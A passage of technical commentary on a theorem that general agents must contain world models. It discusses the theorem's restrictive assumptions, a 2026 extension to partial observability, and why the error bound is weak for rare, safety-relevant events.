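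The theorem has a proof, and an agent without an accurate model would fail at some of the goals. But the theorem covers fewer cases than the paper's title suggests. It applies only if the agent can see the complete state of its surroundings, and if those surroundings have a finite number of states, follow rules that never change, and let the agent get from any state to any other. Real agents deal with hidden facts and with actions nobody can undo. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings.

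The theorem limits how inaccurate the model can be, but it does not describe a mechanism. The agent's choices contain the information, and the agent may or may not use it to plan. The limit also doesn't help much with rare events. If an event has a probability of 0.001 and the agent is perfect at sequences of 101 steps, the theorem allows an error of 0.0045, more than four times the probability. Such an agent could treat the event as impossible, and many accidents that safety engineers worry about are at least as rare.
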